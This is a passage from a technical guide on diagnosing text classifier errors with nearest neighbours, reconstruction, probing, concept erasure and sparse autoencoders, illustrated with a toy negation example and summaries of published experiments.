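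| Head | "Not good at all", before | After | "Not bad", before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Refitted | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Both heads receive the same vectors, so a probe for negation does equally well for both. Only the erasure shows that the original head ignores negation and the refitted one relies on it. Even with the refitted head, "not good at all" is still labelled positive, although its score drops by 2. Recording the scores as well as the labels is therefore useful.

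In an earlier experiment described by Belinkov, researchers used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's vectors while it processed a sentence. The adjustment had little effect on ordinary text but improved the model's results on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement, so some probes do find information that a model uses. Changing a property's value is also closer to a repair than deleting the property is.

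### What erasure can damage

Each round of INLP removes a direction from the vector, along with any other information stored there. Fifty rounds would remove 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions. If the label then changes, the cause may be the loss of the property or of the other information. An engineer should at least compare the result with removing 50 random directions.

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a more economical method. It finds the smallest change to the vectors, on average, that leaves no covariance between them and the property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a yes-or-no property this removes at most one direction, after a rescaling of the coordinates. Linear probes trained on the result can then do no better, as measured by their average loss, than a constant guess. When the property's value z is known for each text, the formula is

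h′ = h − d (z − z̄)

where z is 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the others, z̄ is its average, and d is the average vector of the texts with the property minus the average of those without.

This smaller change can still mislead. In the five toy training texts, only "not bad" contains a negation. Its vector is (−1, 1), and the others average (0, 0), so d is (−1, 1) and z̄ is 0.2. Erasing negation from "not good at all" gives

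(1, 1) − 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (1.8, 0.2)

The score rises from 1 to 1.8 because LEACE changed the sentiment coordinate. It did so because "not" occurs only with "bad" in these texts, which makes sentiment slightly predictive of negation. An engineer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the head had been using the negation.

Balanced texts solve this problem. If the engineer instead fits the eraser on "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", d is (0, 1) and z̄ is 0.5. "Not good at all" becomes (1, 0.5) and its score stays at 1, which correctly shows that the head does not use negation. Real data are harder to balance because negation may also correlate with length, topic or formality.

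Other methods try to protect particular information. SPLINCE, for example, erases the property while keeping the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged. RLACE optimises two components against each other, a linear predictor to recover the property and a restricted transformation to prevent that recovery (*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, 2026).

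Erasure can also be incomplete. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes between removing a property from the data as a whole and removing it within each group of texts that share a task label, and the first does not guarantee the second. After the unbalanced erasure in the toy example, the three favourable training texts have sentiment values of 0.8, 1.8 and −0.2. The −0.2 belongs to "not bad", so a probe could still pick out the negated text among the three without error.

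LEACE and INLP also target only what linear probes can detect. This suits experiments that erase a property just before a linear head. If the engineer erases negation at an early layer, later layers may recover it through a more complex function, or from other word positions that still hold "not". An unchanged label is then weak evidence that the classifier ignores negation.

### Right answers inside wrong outputs

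Several 2026 experiments found the right answer in a model's hidden representation when the model had answered wrongly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on prompts that assigned one word to a first key and another word to a second, with filler text after each. The model then had to report the word assigned to the first key. There were about 50 possible answers, so guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

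With 256 tokens of filler, the small model Qwen2.5-3B often chose the wrong word. On those errors, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, but a probe on a middle layer recovered it only 8% of the time. The last-layer figure fell as the task got harder. It was 39% with 512 tokens of filler. In a version where the same key received several values in turn, it was 35% with 256 tokens and 12% with 512.

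Karim and colleagues define two quantities for a right answer V, a hidden representation H and the model's output Y:

available information = I(V; H)

used information = I(V; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The model's output depends only on the hidden representation, so it can't carry more information about V than the representation does. If a probe's predictions carry more information about V than the model's outputs do, the model must not be using all the information available. In one setting with 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 answers right, but it got 399 right when the researchers repeated the correct assignment at intervals in the filler.

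This kind of experiment can give a false result when the classifier has only two labels. If the classifier wrongly answers "positive", the right answer must be "negative", so a probe trained only on errors can reach 100% accuracy by learning to reverse the head's output. Reversing the sentiment is always right on "not good" and "not bad" but wrong on "good" and "bad". The toy classifier did not contain a correct answer that a better linear head could have read out.

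Having 50 possible answers makes this shortcut much less useful, but Karim and colleagues trained their probe on the errors alone. Their result shows that the right word was readable from those vectors, but a single linear rule might not work on both the errors and the prompts the model already answered correctly. For a text classifier, it is safer to train the probe on all kinds of text, test it on held-out errors, and check that it does not break correct predictions.

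### Properties that nobody thought to name

A probe can only test for a property that someone has already named and labelled. Belinkov considers this limit inherent to probing. The limit steers researchers towards properties that already have datasets, many of them only in English, and towards properties they expect to matter. An engineer who suspected that short texts confused the toy classifier could probe for length, run every control and still miss negation.

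Trying many properties also risks false positives. Testing 20 properties at each of BERT's 12 layers means making 240 comparisons between errors and controls. At the usual 5% threshold, about 12 of them would look significant even if none of the properties had anything to do with the errors. A promising result therefore needs a second test on errors that weren't used to find it.

Belinkov cites one attempt to relax the limit, in which the probe forms its own groups of texts or words while it learns to predict a broader property. Some of the groups matched familiar categories, such as words that refer to people, and others were new. Someone still has to choose the broader property and work out what each new group has in common.

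## Judging whether an explanation of an error is right

An explanation of an error is a claim about its cause, which is rarely known for real errors. Engineers can therefore start by planting a spurious cue in the training data and checking whether a method finds it. Next, they can scramble the classifier's weights to see whether the explanations change, ask a reader to predict the classifier's outputs from an explanation, and make the repair the explanation suggests to see whether the error goes away. They can use the first two tests to judge a method in general and the last two to judge a single explanation. This order makes sense because a method that misses a planted cue probably isn't worth testing in a human study.

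### Planting a known cause

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) introduces a planted-cue test for methods that score the importance of each word. These methods can disagree completely. In one film review, one method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, while two others ranked it as the least important.

In the simplest version of the test, the researchers invent one token for each label. They insert these tokens into copies of real training texts and set each copy's label to match its token, whatever the text says. The copies make the training set 20% larger. The researchers train one classifier on the larger set and another on the original.

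The next step is to check that the first classifier uses the cue. On new texts whose labels follow the tokens, its accuracy should be close to 100%, while the other classifier's should be at chance. With BERT, the first classifier scored at least 99.7% and the other 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

In a harder version, the order of two tokens determines the label. The check is essential here because some models cannot learn such a cue. The toy classifier, for example, ignores order because it adds up its word vectors.

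The main score is precision at k, where k is the number of tokens in the cue:

p@k = (cue tokens among the k highest-ranked words) / k, averaged over all texts

A second score, the mean rank, is how far down the ranking a reader has to go, on average, to find the whole cue. If a method ranks the two tokens of a cue first and second in one text but first and fifth in another, its precision is 0.75 and its mean rank is 3.5. Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple cues, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT.

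To study errors, an engineer needs a token that contradicts the true label. They can take held-out texts that both classifiers get right and insert the token for the opposite label. If only the classifier trained with the cue then gets a text wrong, the cue caused the error. Bastings and colleagues also tried tokens that contradicted the original labels and got very similar results.

For nearest neighbours, the engineer can count how many of the retrieved training texts contain the same token as the error. In a balanced dataset, each token occurs in a twelfth of the enlarged training set, so five random texts would include at least one with the token 35% of the time. If the search covers only texts with the wrongly predicted label, this rises to 60%. Finding the token in three of the five texts is much stronger evidence, because five random texts would include three or more with it only 0.5%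 of the time in the full search and 3.5% in the restricted one.

Nearest-neighbour explanations are best tested with the number of neighbours that someone will read. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) evaluates sets of 1, 5, 10 or 25 training examples instead of a ranking of the whole training set. People who don't know the cue should also try to say what the neighbours have in common, since the search doesn't identify a cause.

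Testing reconstruction requires a decoy, a second invented token that is as common as the cue but unrelated to the label. A decoder that returns the whole text will always return the cue, so the test should measure how much more often the decoder returns the cue than the decoy. The same comparison works for SAE features and NLA claims.

A probe may well detect the decoy token as easily as the cue token. But erasing information about the cue from the hidden representation should correct the errors, while erasing information about the decoy should not.

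Researchers can also test methods that describe groups of errors by checking whether they recover known patterns. Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* that Premise recovers such patterns even when the vocabulary is large and the numbers of errors and correct predictions are very unequal.

Finding a planted cue is only a minimum requirement for an explanation method, because most real errors have a much less clear cause than an invented token that always determines the label.

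### Scrambling the classifier's weights

The sanity check for nearest neighbours compares the trained classifier with an untrained copy. The scrambling test extends this check to any kind of explanation and needs no planted cue. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* used the test on measures that rank training examples, with 500 test examples in each of ten runs.

The paper also has two tests of whether the top-ranked training example looks reasonable. In the identical class test, the training example must have the label the model predicted for the test example. In the identical subclass test, the researchers randomly merge the original classes into two larger ones, and the training example must come from the same original class as the test example. The table gives average success rates across image, text and tabular datasets.

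| Measure | Scrambling test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, last layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

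Influence functions and the gradient dot product did poorly on the class tests because they favoured a few training examples with very large gradients, whatever the test example was. Cosine similarity avoids this because it ignores the size of the gradients.

However, the identical class test is a doubtful guide to errors. The toy classifier labels "not good at all" positive, so the test would reject F ("not good", labelled negative), the one training text that shows the right label. F has a gradient cosine of −1, the lowest possible, while A ("good plot") and C ("bad plot") both have 0.71. The test would also reject C for its negative label, although C supports the wrong prediction as much as A does. The paper presents both class tests as measures of plausibility, and a high score on them does not show that an example influenced the prediction.

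For reconstruction and probing, the engineer has to train a new decoder or probe on the scrambled classifier. A small drop in accuracy would mean that most of the original result came from the text or the network's design.

Scrambling the classification head alone is another useful check. Neighbours, reconstructions and probes usually depend only on the hidden representation, so they stay the same if every predicted label changes. For example, they are the same for the toy classifier's original head and the refitted one. Explaining how the two heads differ requires a test that involves the head, such as erasing the negation.

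Passing the scrambling test proves little by itself, because a method that used the classifier's weights to pick words at random would also give different results for the two models.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

Someone with a correct explanation should be better at predicting the classifier's outputs on new texts. But if the classifier is right 94% of the time, a reader can ignore the explanation, guess the true label every time and predict 94% of the outputs correctly. Testing on equal numbers of errors and correct predictions reduces the accuracy of this strategy to 50%.

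The texts should also distinguish rival explanations. "The classifier ignores 'not'" and "The classifier treats 'not' as praise" both fit the error on "not good at all". The text "not bad" can separate them, and the original head labels it negative while the refitted head labels it positive.

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) used three tasks with human participants to compare nine methods for selecting words or short phrases, including two random baselines. In the first task, participants saw the words highlighted for two classifiers and chose the more reasonable classifier. On Amazon reviews, the better classifier had an F1 of 0.90 and the worse one 0.81. In the second task, participants saw only the selected phrases and guessed the label. In the third, they saw phrases for and against an uncertain prediction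 and guessed the true label.

A method gained 1 point for a confident correct answer and lost 1 point for a confident wrong one. Less confident answers gained or lost half a point. The methods differed in which of these purposes they served well.

The second task comes closest to testing explanations of errors, because when the classifier mislabelled a text, the method scored points if participants guessed the same wrong label. But participants guessed the label of the same text that the explanation was for. A method that returned the word "positive" for every positive prediction would get full marks without explaining anything, so asking participants to guess the classifier's labels for new texts is a better test.

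*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) tested its explanations on new texts. The system groups a classifier's errors into clusters and uses two language models together to refine a written description of each cluster. In the user study, 24 workers judged whether new texts matched a cluster. They were right 79.2% of the time with the description and 62.5% with example texts from the cluster. They were also slightly faster with the description, taking 177 seconds instead of 185.

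This suggests that a sentence can convey what a group of errors has in common better than examples can, which is a reason to summarise nearest neighbours in words. However, 24 workers is a small sample, and they were not asked to predict the classifier's output, which can be correct even for a text that matches a cluster. The clusters also come from a separate embedding model, so even a perfect description of a cluster may not identify what the classifier responded to.

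Some explanations can be tested without a reader. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) write each suspected cue as a short program that returns true or false for any text. They then select texts that contain the cue but whose true label differs from the one it suggests. If the classifier predicts the suggested label more often for these texts than for texts without the cue, the cue helps to predict its errors. This is only a correlation, so they then edit the texts as a further test.

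### Do better examples help people?

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested example-based explanations in *Comparables XAI* with 330 participants, who estimated house prices and salaries. One group saw similar cases with their known values. Another also saw a series of small changes leading from each case to the one being estimated, with the AI model's estimate of how much each change affected the value. The second group made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges for their estimates. Simpler adjustments, which assumed that each attribute had a constant effect, did not clearly help. Participants did better with two examples than with one, and worse with four than with three.

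The same idea could make nearest neighbours more useful for text. The toy classifier gives "not bad" a score of −1. Changing "bad" to "good" raises the score to 1, and then deleting "not" leaves it unchanged. These two edits show which word the head responds to, whereas the neighbour alone does not.

However, the participants estimated true values, not the model's outputs. An explanation that helps people understand a good model will usually help them estimate both, but a faithful explanation of a mistake could make their estimates of the true value worse. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) comes closer to error analysis. Its method, which uses important features to choose neighbours, helped non-experts detect a model's errors without lowering their confidence in correct classifications, although detecting an error is easier than identifying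 its cause.

### Language models in place of human readers

Human studies are slow and hard to repeat, so Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether language models could replace the participants. They adapted five human studies for 14 models and, not expecting the raw scores to match, compared how people and models ranked the types of explanation.

A model is sure to rank two explanations in the same order as people do if

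|difference between the model's errors| < |difference between the human averages|

where the model's error for an explanation is its average score minus the human average. In one of the original studies, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels with 63.6% accuracy from counterfactual explanations and 61.4% from causal ones. A model that overrated the causal explanations by three points relative to the counterfactual ones would reverse the order. Overrating both by ten points would not matter.

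The results were mixed on the task closest to repairing a classifier, in which 70 healthcare professionals had used explanations to improve a model's training data. The rankings of 12 of the 14 language models correlated positively with the human ranking, but the correlation was clearly different from zero for only five. Language models therefore seem suitable for rejecting weak explanations early, but not for choosing between two good ones.

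### Why a convincing explanation can mislead

Suppose the refitted toy classifier labels "not good at all" positive. Its head gives negation a positive weight, so "not" raises the score. Most readers would nevertheless accept the explanation that the classifier ignored "not", because a person who made the same mistake would probably have overlooked the word. An engineer who acted on that explanation by increasing the weight on negation from 2 to 3 would make the error worse, raising the score from 3 to 4.

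People judge an explanation partly by whether it would be a good reason for the label, so the true explanation of an error can seem less convincing than a false one. Comparing an explanation with words experts have highlighted has the same weakness. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that an explanation that doesn't match those words may still be right, because the model may have reasoned differently from the experts.

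Training examples may be especially persuasive. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports user studies in which explanations based on examples or rules often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. User ratings do not solve this problem. In *Comparables XAI*, people's accuracy differed between types of explanation, but their ratings of ease of use did not differ significantly.

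A description can also be true of the input but irrelevant to the prediction. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognised a brambling, a kind of finch. Earlier methods explained this with phrases such as "birdseed", which matched the picture but would fit many birds. The paper's method, FaithTrace, produced "orange mottled plumage".

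FaithTrace turns each phrase into a direction v in the space of hidden representations and measures how quickly the score g of the predicted class rises along it:

influence = ∇g(h) · v

"Contains praise" and "contains a negation" are both true of "not good at all", but only the first explains the score the original toy head gives it. "Contains praise" corresponds to the direction (1, 0), which has an influence of 1, while "contains a negation" corresponds to (0, 1), which has an influence of 0.

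Yamauchi and colleagues found that in ResNet-50, a standard network, the direction for an earlier method's top phrase lowered the predicted class's score in 39% of cases, compared with 3.6% for FaithTrace. The comparison favours FaithTrace because it chooses its phrases by the same measure, but 39% is still a serious problem for the earlier method. The measure also depends on how well the direction represents the phrase. If the direction for "negation" also included some negative sentiment, negation would seem to matter to a head that ignored it.

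### Editing the text, then repairing the classifier

A repair tests whether acting on an explanation reduces similar errors on held-out data. Retraining takes time, so it makes sense to try editing the suspected cue out of some texts first.

In *UNMASK*, a language model rewrites each text to remove a cue without changing the correct label, and a second model checks the result. Of 100 accepted edits sampled, 94 kept the label. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten cues this way on classifiers trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Removing the cue lowered the probability of the associated label for nine cues with BERT but only six with RoBERTa. Having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second multiplied the odds of the associated label by about ten in the data, but neither classifier relied on this cue.

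Unchanged predictions are harder to interpret. On two sets of film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 cues that had enough data, by the same test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because the task is about sentiment words. But an edit that preserves the label may replace one favourable word with another. A classifier that relied on both words would give nearly the same output, so this test cannot show that the original word played no part in an error.

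To repair the MNLI classifiers, the researchers reduced the models' reliance on the confirmed cues and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs where relying on shared words leads to mistakes. The best method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.41% to 64.99%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. Identifying the cues was therefore useful beyond the dataset where they were found.

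Different repair methods can also lead to conflicting conclusions about the same explanations. Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK's cues with the ten single words most closely associated with the labels in a set of online comments. They repaired BERT in two ways. One retrained only the head on balanced groups of texts. The other, called product of experts, trained the classifier alongside a small model that used only the cues, so that the classifier would be less likely to learn them. The table gives accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, which they defined by toxicity and by the identities that the comments mention. Without repair, this accuracy was 58.97%.

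| Source of the cues | Retrained head | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| UNMASK | 71.84% | 65.96% |
| Single words | 64.80% | 69.34% |

UNMASK's cues seem better with one repair and worse with the other, so an engineer who tried only one repair would probably draw the wrong conclusion about the cues.

A repair can also fail because the explanation, though correct, is incomplete. The neighbours of "not good at all" correctly suggest that the training data contain no complaint with "not good", but adding one is not enough to fix the error while the classifier's head remains linear.

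An improvement after a repair also needs a comparison, because more training data often helps whether or not the explanation is right. When Menon and Srivastava used DISCERN's descriptions to create or select new training texts, the classifiers improved more than when example errors from the same clusters were used instead. This comparison is fairer than one with no repair. The engineer should also count new errors, because removing one spurious cue can strengthen another, as happened with colour words and "not" in Rajani and colleagues' experiment.

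### When word counts can pass the test

A benchmark for explanations can itself contain spurious cues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines benchmarks in which a language model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and has to identify the step that caused the failure. In one of them, Who&When Pro, researchers planted an error at one step of each run. The model should have to compare steps to find the error, for instance by noticing that the agent claims to have a book it never found.

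Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on word frequencies to find the step in an agent's log where an error had been planted. It scored each step separately and chose the one with the highest score. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which was given the whole log, found 58.8% of the errors in the first system. The classifier gave its largest weights to common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

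The first system had an even simpler cue. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Xu and Gao fine-tuned small language models on these runs, and the models reached at least 99.7% accuracy. When the researchers added reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the accuracy of these models fell by 31 to 99 points. Models without this fine-tuning lost at most 9 points.

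Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with errors that agents made on their own. The table gives the share of errors that each method located.

| Type of failure | Word frequencies in one step | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural failures | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The overall result was a tie, but there was a large difference on natural failures, which matter more in practice. Some of that difference may come from the subject matter, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural ones came from other tasks.

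The planted-cue test for text classifiers has the same weakness. If one invented token always goes with one label, counting how often each word occurs with each label in the training data can find it without using the classifier. Any method under test should have to beat this count. The version with two ordered tokens is harder to pass this way, because neither token alone predicts a label. It also helps to include some natural errors whose causes the engineer has confirmed by editing the texts.

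## What the three methods find on the same errors

The toy classifier labels "not good at all" positive, and each method gives a different explanation. The nearest training texts are "good plot", "good, good fun" and "not bad", all correctly labelled positive. A decoder rebuilds "not good" from the hidden representation but only "good" from the score, so "not" is lost between the two. A probe detects the negation in the hidden representation, but erasing the negation there doesn't change the score.

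These answers are compatible because they concern different stages, from the training data to the final score. The table compares them with the five possible causes of an error.

| Possible cause | Nearest neighbours | Reconstruction | Probe and erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gold label is wrong | cannot tell | cannot tell | cannot tell |
| "Not" was lost before the hidden representation | cannot tell | ruled out | ruled out |
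| "Not" is present but the head ignores it | cannot tell | supported | confirmed |
| "Not" is a spurious cue for praise | suggested | cannot tell | ruled out |
| The training data lack a similar case | supported | cannot tell | cannot tell |

Only rereading the text can settle the first row. The one training text with "not" is positive, so the neighbours suggest a spurious cue. They also support the last row, because a second search among the negative texts finds only "bad plot" and "bad, bad acting", neither of which contains "not".

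The refitted head makes the same mistake because it treats negation as praise, and only the erasure distinguishes it from the original head. A decoder fitted to the new scores turns the test text's score of 3 into (2.45, 0.27), which is closest to "good, good". The decoded text again lacks "not", although this head relies heavily on that word.

### The closest published comparison

No published study seems to compare all three kinds of method on a text classifier's errors. The closest is *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), which uses image classifiers trained to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. It compares methods that highlight important pixels, influence functions that rank the training images, and TCAV. TCAV resembles a probe and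 measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

When the researchers tested for the cue directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Influence functions ranked more training images with the cue near the top for all three. But when the researchers used only ordinary images and concepts, neither method reliably distinguished classifiers that relied on the cue from those that did not.

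They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. Among people who had been warned about possible cues, it fell to 2 with TCAV but stayed at 3 with the others. The explanations raised some doubt, but people clearly rejected the classifier only when they knew what to look for and could test for it.

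*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Starting from an error should also make these cues easier to find, because a cue that caused the error is in the misclassified text, whereas people looking at ordinary examples may never come across it.

### When finding the information does not fix the error

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of finding helps to correct a model. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. The model detected 65 of the hazards and missed 79. A linear probe on one of its layers separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

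Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it outputs. They get that figure by subtracting the share of hazards detected from an AUROC, which is a different measure. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe was right on 96% of the cases and the model on 70%.

Even this gap is probably too large, because a keyword list was used to judge whether the model had detected a hazard. The list included "contact your provider", for example, but the model often wrote about the patient in the third person. With a better list, the model was scored as detecting 105 of the 144 hazards, so about half of the original 79 errors were probably scoring mistakes.

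The dataset may also have made the probe's task easier. A physician wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, and the other half were real messages about patients. A probe that recognised only the source, and labelled every case by the physician a hazard, would be right 80% of the time and have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe on the first layer already had an AUROC of 0.96, which suggests that much of the signal was in the vocabulary. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the text would help show how much the model contributed.

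Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the model's activations. The table gives the best result for each method. The last two rows come from Steerling-8B, a model designed to process text through thousands of named concepts.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Raising 20 SAE features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
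| Adding a correction direction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Switching off concepts linked to hazards | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The correction direction is the average vector of the detected hazards minus the average vector of the missed ones. At a tenth of the strength used at layer 23, it corrected five errors and lost five correct detections, while a random direction corrected seven and lost seven. The researchers did not test a random direction at full strength. They calculated the correction direction from the same cases they were trying to correct, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

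These counts cover only the hazards, so they don't show how many of the 256 harmless cases became false alarms. The toy classifier shows how a correction can cause false alarms. Its correctly detected complaints, C and E, have an average vector of (−1.5, 0), and the missed complaint has the vector (1, 1). Adding the difference, (−2.5, −1), to the missed complaint corrects its label, but adding it to "good plot" makes the classifier label that text negative too.

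The SAE result is weak evidence against SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only these 400 cases, and an average token activated 1,455 features, compared with at most 8 in the SAE that Kerrigan and colleagues used. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the change may have been too small.

A probe can still be useful when these corrections fail. Basu and colleagues suggest running one alongside the model to flag likely errors for a person to check. The probe would need testing on new cases from a single source, so that it could not succeed by recognising who wrote them.

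### SAE features compared with ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 binary classification datasets. Both used a language model's vector at the last token of each text. The SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 SAE features of that vector that differed most between the two classes. The ordinary probes were five methods applied to the vector itself, including logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour vote.

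For each dataset, the researchers used validation data to choose the best method. Including SAE probes among the options did not improve the test results. An SAE probe was chosen on 14 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also failed to help when there were few examples, one class was rare or some training labels were wrong.

They generalised worse too. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. An engineer who named the feature "living rooms" from English examples would wrongly expect it to work in French too.

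The comparison depends heavily on the baseline. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE features in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they described as preliminary. They used each feature's highest value across all the tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they too could use the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

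Newer SAEs have not changed the results much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports clear gains on another benchmark but only marginal ones on these 113 datasets. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a study with positive results for SAEs also combined information across tokens, so combining tokens cannot by itself explain the disagreement. Settling the disagreement would require an experiment that kept the model, data and classifier the same.

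Kantamneni and colleagues also used both methods to look for faults in datasets. One SAE feature responded to ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. Many sentences where the feature conflicted with the gold label really were ungrammatical. Logistic regression on the original vectors revealed the same problem. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences.

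In another dataset, the task was to separate AI-written text from human text. An SAE feature with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The researchers again found the same cue with logistic regression, by checking which tokens it responded to in other text. The SAE was still useful because it led them to both problems first and came with tools for inspecting each feature.

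### Predicting the type of failure

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) includes the text-based comparison that Basu and colleagues lack. The researchers studied wrong solutions that two sizes of Qwen3, an open reasoning model, gave to hard maths problems. To find where each solution went wrong, they restarted the model several times from different points and counted how often it reached the right answer.

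In some solutions, the success rate was never above 10%. In others, it was higher until a certain step, then stayed at or below 10%. The rest were near misses, where the model could still have succeeded from every point tested. The researchers trained classifiers to tell problems of the first type from problems of the second, using one completed wrong solution per problem.

| Information used | AUROC, smaller model | AUROC, larger model |
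|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| Hidden representations | 0.580 | 0.646 |
| Best baseline without either | 0.618 | 0.666 |

The baselines used features such as the question's wording, the solution's text and length, and the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. They did better than probes on the hidden representations, so without this comparison the probes would have seemed more informative than they were.

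The sparse features came from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate what part of a layer computes. The features contain no information beyond what is in the hidden representations, but they may make it easier for a simple classifier to use. There are also at least 40 times as many of them, and the researchers did not test a random encoding of the same size. The procedure set negative values to zero and reduced each total to high or low, which suits sparse features and may have put the hidden representations at a disadvantage.

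Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance to count only gains of at least 0.05 over the best baseline. The sparse features gained 0.055 with the larger model and 0.049 with the smaller one, so only the larger model's gain counted. After the researchers removed problems whose labels were doubtful, the gains rose to 0.083 and 0.065, and both counted.

Two probes on the same hidden representations also tended to rank the failures in opposite orders. With the larger model, a probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct scored a solution ruined by one step above a near miss 76% of the time. A probe trained partly on the success rates did so only 40% of the time. The probes differed in several other ways, so the training labels may not be the only reason for the gap, but a probe's score for an error depends partly on how the probe was trained.

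No individual probe located the step that ruined the solution better than a rule based only on the solution's length. With the smaller model, a probe trained to find that step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule.

### The methods side by side

The table lists the three kinds of reconstruction separately because they need different resources and fail in different ways. All five methods need access to the classifier's hidden representations.

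| Method | Unit returned | What else it needs | Cost | What an empty result may mean | Typical false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | a training text | labelled training data | low | the data lack the case, or many texts each contribute a little | "These texts caused the error" |
| Text decoder | words | texts for training the decoder | moderate, for each layer | the decoder failed to recover a word | "The classifier used every word that came back" |
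| SAE | a feature | thousands of texts, and names for the features | moderate | another feature covers the property | "The feature's name is the reason for the label" |
| NLA | a paragraph | a classifier built on a model that can generate text | very high, unless a suitable NLA exists | the description left the property out | "It rebuilds the vector, so it must be true" |
| Probe | whether a named property is present | texts labelled for that property | low, apart from the labelling | the probe is too simple, or the information is at another position | "The classifier uses this property" |

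An SAE can lack a feature for a general property because a narrower feature already covers it, which Lamsiyah and colleagues call absorption. The toy SAE, for example, has a feature for "not bad" but none for "not".

### An order of work

The engineer should first check the gold label and find a control text. In experiments by Basu et al. and Subhnil et al., correcting the scoring or removing doubtful labels changed the results considerably.

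Nearest neighbours are the best place to start when the training data are available and nobody has a theory about the error. If several of the nearest texts with the wrongly predicted label share a suspicious word, the engineer can delete it from the misclassified text and see whether the label changes. If the nearest text with the correct label is a close match, the next step is to examine the head with a probe. If neither label has a similar text, it is reasonable to try adding a few texts like the misclassified one and retraining.

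Reconstruction makes more sense when there is no training set to search, as with a prompted model, or when the neighbours have nothing obvious in common. For a single error, decoding successive layers can show roughly at which layer a word disappears. An SAE is more worthwhile when the engineer expects to investigate many questions about the same classifier, because its features can be reused. An NLA is practical mainly when one already exists for the underlying model.

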